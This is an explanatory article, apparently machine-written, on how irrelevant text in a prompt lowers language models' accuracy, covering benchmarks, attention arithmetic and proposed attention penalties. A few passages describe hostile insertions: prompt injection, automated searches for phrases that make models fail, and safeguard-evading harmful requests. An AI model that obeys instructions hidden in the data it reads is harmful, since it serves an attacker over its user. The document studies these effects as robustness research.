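# Distraction of language models by irrelevant text, and training penalties on attention to it

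## Irrelevant context, attention and auxiliary losses

A large language model's answer depends on the text in its input, which often includes text irrelevant to the question. Irrelevant text can make the model answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right, an effect researchers call distraction. One remedy is to insert irrelevant text into the training examples and add a term to the training objective that penalises the model for attending to it.

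*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of that period, on a short arithmetic problem. Maria buys soap at $8.00 a bar, each bar lasts her two months, and the model has to work out how much she spends on soap in a year. It correctly answered $48, the price of six bars. When the researchers added a sentence saying that Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturiser every ten months, the model multiplied $8.00 by twelve and answered $96. When they prompted it to split this longer problem into sub-questions first, it applied the neighbour's ten months to Maria's soap and answered $960. The second mistake is easy to trace, because the irrelevant number appears in the working. The first is harder to explain, because the model went wrong without using that number.

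That model is long obsolete, but reasoning models of 2025 made similar mistakes on even simpler questions. The prompts in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) begin "You have an apple and an orange", continue with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and end by asking how many fruits there are. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect when it reasoned briefly, but fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer.

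### Distractors, evidence and four kinds of inserted text

A distractor is text in the input that has no bearing on the correct answer, and evidence is text that the correct answer depends on. In the soap problem, the neighbour's shopping is a distractor because removing it leaves the correct answer at $48. The price and the two months are evidence; changing the price, for example, would change the correct answer. Both definitions refer to the correct answer rather than the model's output, so text can be a distractor whether or not it affects the model.

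Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, object that the word "irrelevant" is too broad. Neither "Messi is a football player" nor "Japan is in Asia" answers the question of which continent Greece is in, but only the second names a continent that a model might wrongly give as the answer. It helps to separate four kinds of inserted text: random, on-topic but useless, false, and hostile.

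Random text is text chosen without regard to the question. It can be a single word, such as "Promotion", which Niu and colleagues put in front of a question about the colour of mangoes. It can also be a coherent sentence on an unrelated subject, such as "Computers are useful" in front of "The capital of Germany is", an example from *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Both groups put stray words and unrelated sentences in separate classes, and Kukreja and colleagues' measurements give some support for this. The lone word "Calculator" lowered the logit of "Berlin" (the model's raw score for that word, before conversion to a probability) by 0.2, while a full sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. The two can still share a label in training, since neither contains anything the model should use.

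Useless text is harder to label when it is on topic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The distractor is in the same sentence as information needed for the answer, so anyone marking the distractors in this problem has to split that sentence.

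Text of this kind can even help. Niu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its most likely continuations included "love" and "football". After they prefixed a sentence about Russian being the primary language in Russia, the top continuations became words such as "Spanish". The prefix carries no information about Argentina, but it makes clear that the answer should be the name of a language. Training the model to disregard every such sentence would remove this benefit.

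Whether a false statement counts as a distractor depends on what it is about. "On the inside, bananas are green" is a distractor in front of a question about the colour of mangoes, because it has no bearing on the answer. Niu and colleagues found that false statements like this raised the score of the misleading word more than true ones did. "The capital of Germany is Munich", in front of a question about the capital of Germany, is relevant but contradicts what the model learned in training, so someone has to decide which of the two the model should follow. Researchers treat that problem separately, under the name of knowledge conflict. A developer who labels such sentences as distractors has already decided that the model should follow its training.

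Hostile text is text that someone inserts to change the model's output, though its wording may look harmless. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) describes an automated search for short phrases that make models fail at mathematics regardless of the problem. One such phrase, a remark that cats sleep most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer when the researchers appended it to a problem. The remark would count as random text if judged by its content alone. The best-known hostile insertion is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model should treat only as data, such as a web page it is summarising.

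However, a misplaced instruction need not come from an attacker. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) presents a test in which the model must translate, polish or otherwise process a reference text containing three stray instruction-like fragments, such as a hint about output format or a preference for some language. The fragments come from a pool of more than 40 types that occur in real documents, and the paper classes them as benign noise. Text is hostile because of the purpose behind it, and it may also be random, useless or false. The difference between hostile text and ordinary noise matters for testing because an attacker can keep rewording an insertion until it works.

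### How a transformer moves information between tokens

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total.

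A layer adds its result to the vector already at a position instead of overwriting it, which is called a residual connection. Whatever a head writes at a position therefore stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities for the next token.

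An attention head needs three vectors. From the position that it is updating it computes a query, q. From each position that it can draw on (in most text-generating models, the same position and all earlier ones) it computes a key, k, and a value, v. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The attention score of token i is sᵢ = q·kᵢ/√d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range.
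2. The softmax function turns scores into attention weights: aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Every weight is positive, and together they sum to 1.
3. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ.

The head's output matrix transforms this sum, and the residual connection adds the result to the position's vector. Each attention weight scales a token's value, so the token's contribution depends on both the weight and the value.

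Attention predates the transformer and was used in the encoder-decoder translation systems of the mid-2010s. In these systems, one recurrent network, the encoder, produced a vector for each input word, and a second, the decoder, wrote the output one word at a time. At each step, the decoder's current state was the query, and the encoder's vectors were both the keys and the values. These networks typically had one set of attention weights per output word, so the attention to a given input word was a single number at each step.

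Transformers rely on self-attention, in which the queries, keys and values come from the same sequence. Every token attends to other tokens in every head of every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, each position after a distractor has 1,024 separate sets of attention weights, so anyone who wants to measure or reduce "attention to the distractor" must first choose which heads, layers and positions to count. Tokens after the distractor can also take up some of its content in the lower layers, before the model begins its answer.

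### A four-token example

Suppose a head at the final position attends to an evidence token with an attention score of 2, a question word with a score of 1, and a filler word such as "the" with a score of 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the evidence receives 7.39/11.11, or 0.67, of the attention. Adding a distractor with a score of 1.5, whose exponential is 4.48, raises the sum to 15.59 and lowers the weights of the other three tokens.

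| Token | Attention score | Weight before insertion | Weight after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 2 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Question word | 1 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Filler | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Distractor | 1.5 | – | 0.29 |

The evidence's score is unchanged and still the highest, but its weight falls because the softmax divides a fixed total among more tokens. Each of the three original tokens keeps about 71% of its earlier weight, and the rest goes to the distractor.

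Suppose each token's value is a single number that measures its support for the correct answer, with 1 for the evidence and 0 for the other tokens. The distractor lowers the head's output from 0.67 to 0.47, even though it supports no answer. If the distractor has a value of −1 because it favours a wrong answer, the output drops to just under 0.2.

Masking the distractor reverses these effects. The mask effectively sets the distractor's score to minus infinity, so the softmax redistributes its 0.29 of the attention to the other three tokens in proportion to their weights, and the evidence returns to 0.67. Kukreja and colleagues apply such a mask to about ten heads per model, without retraining. Masking requires knowing which positions to block, and in ordinary use nobody has marked them.

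### Auxiliary losses and the idea of an attention penalty

Training could in principle teach the model to make that selection itself. To train a model is to adjust its parameters so that a number called the loss goes down. For language models the main loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. It depends only on the output, and any internal route to the right token counts equally. An auxiliary loss is a further term that shapes something other than the output:

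L = L_task + λR

Here L_task is the main loss, R measures the property that the developer wants to reduce, and λ sets the weight of R. Niu and colleagues use an objective of this form to find the attention heads responsible for distraction, while keeping the model's own parameters fixed. The first term favours switching off heads whose removal widens the gap between the correct word's logit and the distracting word's. The second term, with λ set to 1, keeps the number of selected heads small.

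An attention penalty is an auxiliary loss that grows with the attention mass on labelled distractors, which is the sum of the attention weights on their tokens. Minimising this penalty together with the task loss favours parameters that produce the right answer while placing little attention on the distractors.

In the simplest version, R is the attention mass itself, which is 0.29 in the four-token example. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, L_task is 0.69, and with λ at 0.5 the total loss is about 0.84. The labels take little work to produce because the developer inserted the distractors and knows where they are. With λ at 0, the attention term vanishes and leaves distractor augmentation, which is training on the same examples with distractors and unchanged target answers. A fair test of the penalty has to compare a model trained with it to one trained with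 augmentation alone and one trained without distractors.

Some evidence suggests the penalty could help. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compared right and wrong answers by Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model, on the misleading arithmetic questions of Gema and colleagues, and found that strong attention to the distractor tokens was far more common when the answer was wrong. This is a correlation in one model, and attention to the distractor may have caused the errors, but a model that has already started reasoning about the irrelevant numbers will presumably also attend to them more as it continues.

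The penalty also doesn't specify which tokens should receive the attention instead. Because the weights sum to 1, other tokens must gain whatever weight the distractor loses. A mask would divide that weight in proportion to their existing weights, but the penalty allows other splits. Suppose that, in the four-token example, training moves almost all of the distractor's 0.29 to the filler word. R is then close to its minimum, but the evidence still has a weight of 0.47.

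## How much irrelevant text lowers accuracy

The basic test of distraction compares a model's accuracy on the same questions with and without irrelevant text in the input. The correct answers stay the same, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the added text caused it. Measured losses range from under one percentage point to more than half of a model's score, depending on the model, the added text and how the researchers chose that text.

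### What the comparison has to control

Inserting irrelevant text makes the input longer, and a model may do worse on long inputs whatever they contain. To separate the effect of length from the effect of content, researchers have to compare distractors of equal length and different content. Accuracy also depends on whether the distractor comes before the evidence, after it, or between the evidence and the question. Topic overlap matters too, because a sentence that shares names or numbers with the question is easier to mistake for evidence.

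The added text must also be irrelevant. The test will mark right answers as wrong if the text changes the correct answer, and will understate the harm if the text helps the model. The sentence about Russian in Russia helped in this way by steering Llama-3.1-8B toward naming a language. Niu and colleagues found that unrelated sentences and random words slightly lowered the correct word's logit in every model they tested except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

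Most current models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers on two runs. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence that irrelevant text lowers accuracy, unless the researchers repeat each run many times.

### Early benchmarks

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added misleading sentences to SQuAD, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In one example, the question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph names John Elway. After the researchers appended "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", a system that had answered correctly switched to Jeff Dean. They built such sentences in four steps:

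1. Change the question so that the new sentence cannot answer the original. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same grammatical or semantic type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
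4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

The main version of the test, AddSent, tries every approved sentence on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent picks an approved sentence at random. Sixteen published systems, none of them a large language model, averaged an F1 score of 75.4 out of 100 on the original paragraphs. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. The average fell to 36.4 on AddSent and about 47 on AddOneSent.

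Part of the difference between AddSent and AddOneSent scores arises because AddSent keeps the worst of several attempts. Human readers' scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on AddSent but only to 89.2 on AddOneSent, since anyone who answers several versions of a question is more likely to get at least one wrong. AddOneSent is the better guide to typical harm, and on it the systems lost nearly 29 points while people lost 3.4. In 96.6% of the system failures that Jia and Liang analysed on AddSent, the wrong answer came from the added sentence.

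Word overlap seems to have contributed, since the systems did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves little in common between the question and the added sentence. An attacker who can query a system repeatedly can also use gibberish. A variant called AddAny searched for ten-word nonsense strings and lowered the average F1 of four systems to 6.7. These strings worked mainly on the system that the search had targeted. Strings built against one system cut its score to 7.6, while the other three still scored between 54 and 61.

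A model can also score well on such a test because it answers ordinary questions well, rather than because it resists distraction. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), a version of BERT, an early transformer language model, had the best AddSent and AddOneSent results of the models compared. The paper attributes this largely to the model's high score on ordinary questions, and a rival system's score dropped less when the irrelevant sentences were added. Training on AddSent's own sentences reduced the drop, but barely helped on a modified version of the test.

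The soap problem comes from GSM-IC, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues built by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. They generated the sentences from templates, varying whether the topic matched the problem, whether the person mentioned was linked to its characters (such as "Jeanne's neighbor"), and whether the number was similar in size to those in the problem. They checked by hand that the additions didn't change the answers. The combinations produced 58,052 problems, and Shi and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on 4,000 of them.

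The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, with several ways of prompting it. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model a worked example with intermediate steps, and least-to-most prompting has it split the problem into sub-questions. Every column after the first is for problems with a distractor.

| Prompting method | No distractor | Distractor | With instruction to ignore it | With distractor in worked example | Majority vote of 20 answers |
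|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 88.1 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 93.4 |
| Python program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 62.2 | 74.6 |
| Chain of thought, no worked example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | – | 64.3 |

Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy most when they matched the problem's topic. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy was 63.1% with on-topic sentences and 80.7% with off-topic ones. The difference was smaller between sentences that mentioned a character linked to the problem and those that didn't (68.3% against 76.6%), and between sentences whose number was similar in size to the problem's numbers and those whose number wasn't (70.2% against 74.6%).

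A one-sentence instruction, "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions", recovered about a quarter of the accuracy that chain-of-thought prompting lost to irrelevant text. Majority voting recovered more, but only part of its gain is resistance to distraction, because it also improves answers to problems without irrelevant text. When the prompt had no worked example, voting raised accuracy on those original problems from 44% to 76%.

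The model was tested on about 40 versions of each of the 100 base problems, with different distractors. With chain-of-thought prompting, it solved only 6% of the problems in every version, which average accuracy doesn't show. Least-to-most prompting with majority voting raised the share to 45%.

Shi and colleagues' choice of base problems probably exaggerates the losses somewhat. They kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, which is why chain-of-thought prompting has 95% accuracy before irrelevant text is added, compared with about 60% on a broader set of problems from the same source. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky, and even a harmless change of wording could have led the model to a wrong answer.

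### Long distractors and reasoning models

GSM-IC adds one sentence, but a model that searches the web or continues an old conversation may have thousands of irrelevant words in its input. *Lost in the Noise* tested seven reasoning models under such conditions on eleven datasets. Three require answers from retrieved documents, three test reasoning in mathematics, science and logic, and three use multiple-choice questions about social bias and about a model's self-awareness and survival instinct. The other two simulate customer-service jobs in which the model uses tools.

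The researchers ran each of 2,766 questions without a distractor and with each of three types: random documents, unrelated chat histories, and "hard negatives", which are texts on a similar subject that don't help answer the question. The retrieval datasets already included hard negatives, and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote them for the other datasets. Most distractors were over 12,000 tokens long. The table gives each model's average score.

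| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
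| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Hard negatives lowered every model's scores the most, as on-topic sentences did in GSM-IC. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the seven models. It is a relative fall in the harmonic mean, a kind of average that one very low score can pull down sharply, and this model scored 0.8 out of 100 on the retail customer-service tasks with hard negatives. An ordinary average of its eleven scores falls by about 45%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the largest fall is 38.3% with the harmonic mean and about 29% with an ordinary average.

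The drop in score also varied greatly by task. Hard negatives cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, where the model must combine facts from several documents, and from 74.8 to 25.2 on the retail tasks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, its score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2.

In the results table of *Lost in the Noise*, hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on BBQ, the social-bias test, from 94.0 to 60.5. Random documents lowered it to 90.0 and random chat to 84.0. The paper nevertheless cites the fall to 60.5 as evidence for its claim that merely random text can undo a model's alignment. Random chat did have a large effect on the survival-instinct questions, where the same model fell from 84.4 to 53.7.

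Distractors sometimes improved safety rather than harming it. Adding random documents to harmful requests worded to get past Gemini-2.5-Pro's safeguards raised the model's average refusal rate from 38.1% to 49.0%.

It is hard to judge how irrelevant the hard negatives were. A language model checked that each generated hard negative neither changed nor revealed the correct answer, and the filtering removed 2.7% of the samples. But the published checking prompts describe the distractor as an "incorrect option", as in a multiple-choice test, although it was usually a long document, so the check may have missed passages that subtly changed the problem.

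### Length, similarity and position

The main comparison in *Lost in the Noise* cannot separate the effect of irrelevance from that of length, because the questions without distractors were also much shorter. Another test mixed types of distractor while keeping their total length constant. The mixtures lowered scores more than any single type did, so content mattered as well as length. As distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer.

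Larger models were generally more robust, but the gains leveled off. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the clearest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion, and the results at 14 and 32 billion were almost identical. Giving models tools such as a search engine and a calculator improved their results when there were no distractors but worsened them when there were. The researchers suggest that the models relied on whatever the tools returned and carried early mistakes into later steps.

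The distractor normally came before the question. Placing an unrelated chat history after the question lowered accuracy more, because the models tended to answer the last message in that history. This error is partly a failure to identify the task, which is different from mistaking a distractor for evidence.

*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested the effect of position more directly by moving the passage that contained the answer. It used a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters, whose training data are public, and questions whose answers appear in those data. The answer passages and distractors were each about 200 words long. The distractors came from documents that ranked highly in a keyword search for the question but did not contain the answer.

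On questions from Google searches, the model was right 22.6% of the time with no passage and 19.4% with only a distractor, so the irrelevant passage kept it from recalling some answers it otherwise could have. With only the passage containing the answer, accuracy was 49.2%. It fell to 44.7% when one distractor came between that passage and the question, and to 37.8% with four.

Accuracy was highest when the answer passage came last, directly before the question, and lowest when it stood between distractors. Every arrangement used passages of equal length, so length cannot explain differences between positions with the same number of distractors. It could explain the drop in accuracy from one distractor to four, because the input also grew by about 600 words. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how large they would be in leading systems.

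### Recent models and changed answers

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested much stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. To separate the effect from chance, they collected 20 answers per question without the added text and 20 with it, spread over ten versions of the text. They turned reasoning off where possible and otherwise used the lowest setting.

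Irrelevant text changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.6 percentage points on the four benchmarks. The effect on individual questions may be larger, because increases and decreases cancel out in an average. For example, if the text made a right answer 10 percentage points more likely on half the questions and 10 points less likely on the other half, average accuracy would stay the same.

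Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change on each question, regardless of direction, and subtracted the amount random variation alone would produce. They call the result instability. It would be 10 points in the example, and it reached 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of those questions fell by an average of 12.2 points after a similar correction. Mistral-Large-3 lost 53.2 points on its worst tenth, although its overall GPQA accuracy fell by only 3.0. The made-up words raised Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's GPQA accuracy by 8.5 points.

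The questions affected by irrelevant text depended almost entirely on the model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the average correlation between changes in two models' answers was zero, so a developer can't find one model's vulnerable questions by testing another. Answers tended to change more when the model's uncertainty was already high, but that uncertainty did not predict whether they would get better or worse.

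These results are compatible with the large losses in *Lost in the Noise*, because made-up words share no topic with the question. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with random tokens, random web pages and conversations about other questions. The instability persisted, but none of these texts deliberately resembled the question. How much accuracy GPT-5.5 would lose with texts that do, known as hard negatives, is unknown. There also appear to be no published results of this kind for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

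The two papers also differ on whether more reasoning helps. Zhang and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting reduced instability somewhat. *Lost in the Noise* sorted five answers to each question by length and found that, with hard negatives, longer answers were correct less often. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, since a misled model may take longer to finish.

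### Remedies without an attention penalty

*Lost in the Noise* also compared ways of reducing this loss of accuracy on three of its models. One was prompting the model to find the relevant passages before answering. Another was supervised fine-tuning on examples with distractors, where the target output was the correct answer and the useful reference information. This is close to distractor augmentation, except that the model also had to reproduce the reference information.

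The remaining two used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. One rewarded only correct, properly formatted answers. The other added a reward called RARE, which the model earned by copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. The scores below are for hard negatives.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
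|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward and RARE | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor type. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. If that is right, the result is evidence of a problem with this way of fine-tuning reasoning models, more than evidence about whether practice with distractors helps. Three methods that used another language model to rewrite or extend the prompt made little difference and sometimes removed information that the task required.

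Reinforcement learning did better, and RARE added about two points to it in each column of the table. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the answer reward. The largest gain the paper gives for RARE on Qwen3-4B, from 35.7 to 55.5 with random documents, appears to be an error, because the eleven scores behind the 55.5 have a harmonic mean of about 44.7. The untrained Qwen models' scores also differ from those in the main benchmark (with hard negatives, the smaller model scores 24.6 here and 32.7 there), so this experiment's scores can safely be compared only with each other.

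### Attention and wrong answers

None of these remedies acts on attention directly. Part of the case for doing so comes from *Lost in the Noise*, which found a correlation between wrong answers and attention to distractors. The study did not change the model's attention to see whether its answers changed, so it doesn't show that attention to distractors causes the errors.

Unless the comparison holds the number of irrelevant statements fixed, errors and attention to those statements could rise together even if neither causes the other. The number varies across Gema and colleagues' questions, and a prompt with five irrelevant statements gives the model more distractor tokens to attend to than a prompt with one, and is probably harder too.

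An experiment could separate these explanations by rerunning the model with less attention to the distractor, changing nothing else, and checking whether the wrong answer becomes right. It would also have to check the answers that were already right, because reducing attention to the distractor could make some of them wrong. *Lost in the Noise* acknowledges that a model may attend to a distractor in order to identify and disregard it.

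## Why inserted text affects the answer

Researchers have proposed several reasons why irrelevant text changes a model's answers. The text may draw attention away from the evidence, supply words that the model copies, or weaken the model's support for the correct answer even when the model copies nothing. All of these effects may stem from training, which seldom rewards a model for ignoring part of its input. More than one explanation can be true, but a penalty on attention would act on only some of the causes.

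### Competition in the softmax

In the four-token example, one distractor lowered the evidence's attention weight from 0.67 to 0.47. A long input may contain thousands of distractor tokens. If the evidence is a single token whose attention score is higher by Δ than that of each of N distractors, the softmax formula simplifies to:

weight on the evidence = 1 / (1 + N·e^(−Δ))

When Δ is 5, the evidence receives 60% of the attention among 100 distractors and 13% among 1,000. Δ has to grow as fast as ln N to keep the evidence's weight constant, which means adding 2.3 for every tenfold increase in distractors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists this crowding among the reasons models make poor use of long inputs.

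The formula assumes that all distractors have the same score, but in practice scores vary. Because the softmax is exponential, the highest-scoring distractors matter most. A distractor token that scores as high as the evidence takes as much attention as about 148 tokens that score 5 lower. A few sentences that resemble the evidence could therefore do more harm than many pages of unrelated prose.

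Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, prove a theorem about the highest-scoring distractor. It rests on three assumptions:

- The input contains one item of evidence, whose attention score never exceeds a limit γ.
- The scores of the N distractors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
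- Whenever the evidence's attention weight is below a threshold ρ, the model answers correctly with a probability of at most a₀, which might be the accuracy of guessing.

A single distractor can push the evidence's weight below ρ if its score exceeds b = γ + τ·ln((1−ρ)/ρ). Here τ is the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax and equals 1 in the ordinary version. The probability that one distractor stays below b is Φ(b/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the probability that all N do so is the Nth power of that. This gives an upper limit on accuracy:

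accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀)·Φ(b/σ)^N

Suppose σ and τ are 1, ρ is one half, γ is 3 and a₀ is 0. Each distractor then has only a 0.135% chance of scoring above 3, yet accuracy cannot exceed 87% with 100 distractors or 26% with 1,000. To keep the accuracy limit from falling as the number of distractors N increases, γ has to grow roughly like σ√(2 ln N).

That growth is necessary but not sufficient, because the theorem covers only the strongest distractor, not the combined weight of the rest. For 1,000 distractors, √(2 ln N) is 3.7. The exponentials of their scores sum to about 1,650 on average, so evidence with a score of 3.7 would receive only about 2% of the attention. It would need a score of about 7.4 to receive half, so the required score grows as ln N, as in the simpler formula.

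Ghaffari and colleagues checked the assumptions on two small open models by measuring how much attention each distractor sentence received. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, the logarithms of these amounts did not follow a normal distribution, and with 100 distractor sentences they were not independent in either model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average maximum was still 93–97% of the predicted √(2 ln N). In Gemma, it was close to the prediction with 20 and 100 sentences but about 50% too high with 50.

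Gemma's answers support the theory less strongly than these measurements do. The model made no mistakes when it had to find a secret code among up to 400 unrelated sentences. It also made none with up to 100 distractors that contained similar codes under other labels, such as "backup code". Accuracy fell to almost zero only when the distractors were copies of the evidence sentence with only the number changed.

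In that last case, nothing in the input identifies the right number. Ghaffari and colleagues mixed such sentences into a set of 50 distractors and ran 15 trials per condition. Accuracy fell to 67% with one such sentence, 33% with two and 7% with five, while guessing among the candidate numbers would give 50%, 33% and 17%. These sentences contradict the evidence, so they are not distractors in the sense used here, and the errors may be due mostly to the question being unanswerable.

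A fairer test used 300 records with identical wording about different fictional characters, and only one record answered the question. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 100% with unrelated records to 88.9% (four errors in 36 valid answers), and GPT-4.1's fell from 100% to 96.7% (two errors in 60). Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. GPT-4.1 cited the correct record even when it gave the wrong answer, so it had found the evidence both times.

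The theorem also predicts that accuracy keeps falling toward a₀ as distractors accumulate. GPT-4o's accuracy on a similar task fell from 100% with 100 surrounding sentences to 80% with 300, but stayed at 80% with 1,000. Ten trials per length are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

Another experiment removed competing text instead of adding it. GPT-4.1 answered 100 questions, each requiring two supporting passages, from inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. A keyword search then cut each input to the 16 best-matching passages. At 512,000 tokens, accuracy on the questions for which the search kept both supporting passages was 71% with the shortened input and 60% with the full one. Up to 32,000 tokens, shortening made no clear difference. The gain at 512,000 tokens fits the theory, but the search reduced the input's length as well as the competing text, so either change may have caused it.

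### Separating length from competition

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separates the effect of input length from that of competing statements by holding the length constant and changing what fills the input. Each input contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random position and ends with a request for that code. The rest is either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or identically worded statements giving the codes of 51 different nouns. Liu tested five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

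Neutral text had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was at least 96% accurate on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements, its accuracy was between 11% and 21% on inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Length can't explain the difference, because the inputs were equally long.

Most of the harm seems to come from contradictions, though. Liu drew the nouns at random, so some of the competing statements gave the river a second code. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy across the five models was 97–100% without a contradiction and 25–52% with at least one. Statements about other nouns therefore do very little harm at these lengths. The experiment doesn't show how much they do in longer inputs, because every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction.

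For each model, Liu measured attention in the eight heads that attended most to the evidence when nothing else surrounded it. Their attention mass on the evidence was 0.51–0.77 in that setting and fell to 0.17–0.31 with competing statements. This attention mass explained 35–58% of the variance in the drop in the correct code's log-probability, while length explained 2–8%. In inputs without contradictions, where the drops were small, attention mass explained only 2–10%. Liu did not change the attention weights, so these are correlations, like the link between attention and errors in *Lost in the Noise*.

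Du and colleagues hid the added text from attention while leaving every other token at its original position. Accuracy still fell, and they concluded that length alone lowers accuracy. When Liu repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, hiding neutral text lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Liu attributes the drop to long gaps between positions, which the model never encountered in training. Blocking all attention to a passage can therefore have effects that deleting it would not.

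Added length can also lower accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without added text and 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, but 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blank space.

Results with unrelated text also fit poorly with dilution as the main cause of harm. Kukreja and colleagues tried irrelevant prefixes of 1 to 300 tokens and found that the fall in the correct word's logit levelled off at about 50 tokens. If dilution caused most of the fall, the logit should have kept falling as the prefix grew. Under softmax, added tokens always take some attention, and this competition probably matters when distractors closely resemble the evidence, but these studies give little reason to think it explains the effect of a few unrelated sentences.

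### Copying words from the context

Distractors can also change the answer by making their own words more likely. Once a token has appeared in the input, the model gives it a higher probability, whether or not it is relevant. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment, and it occurs even with random words and words from false statements.

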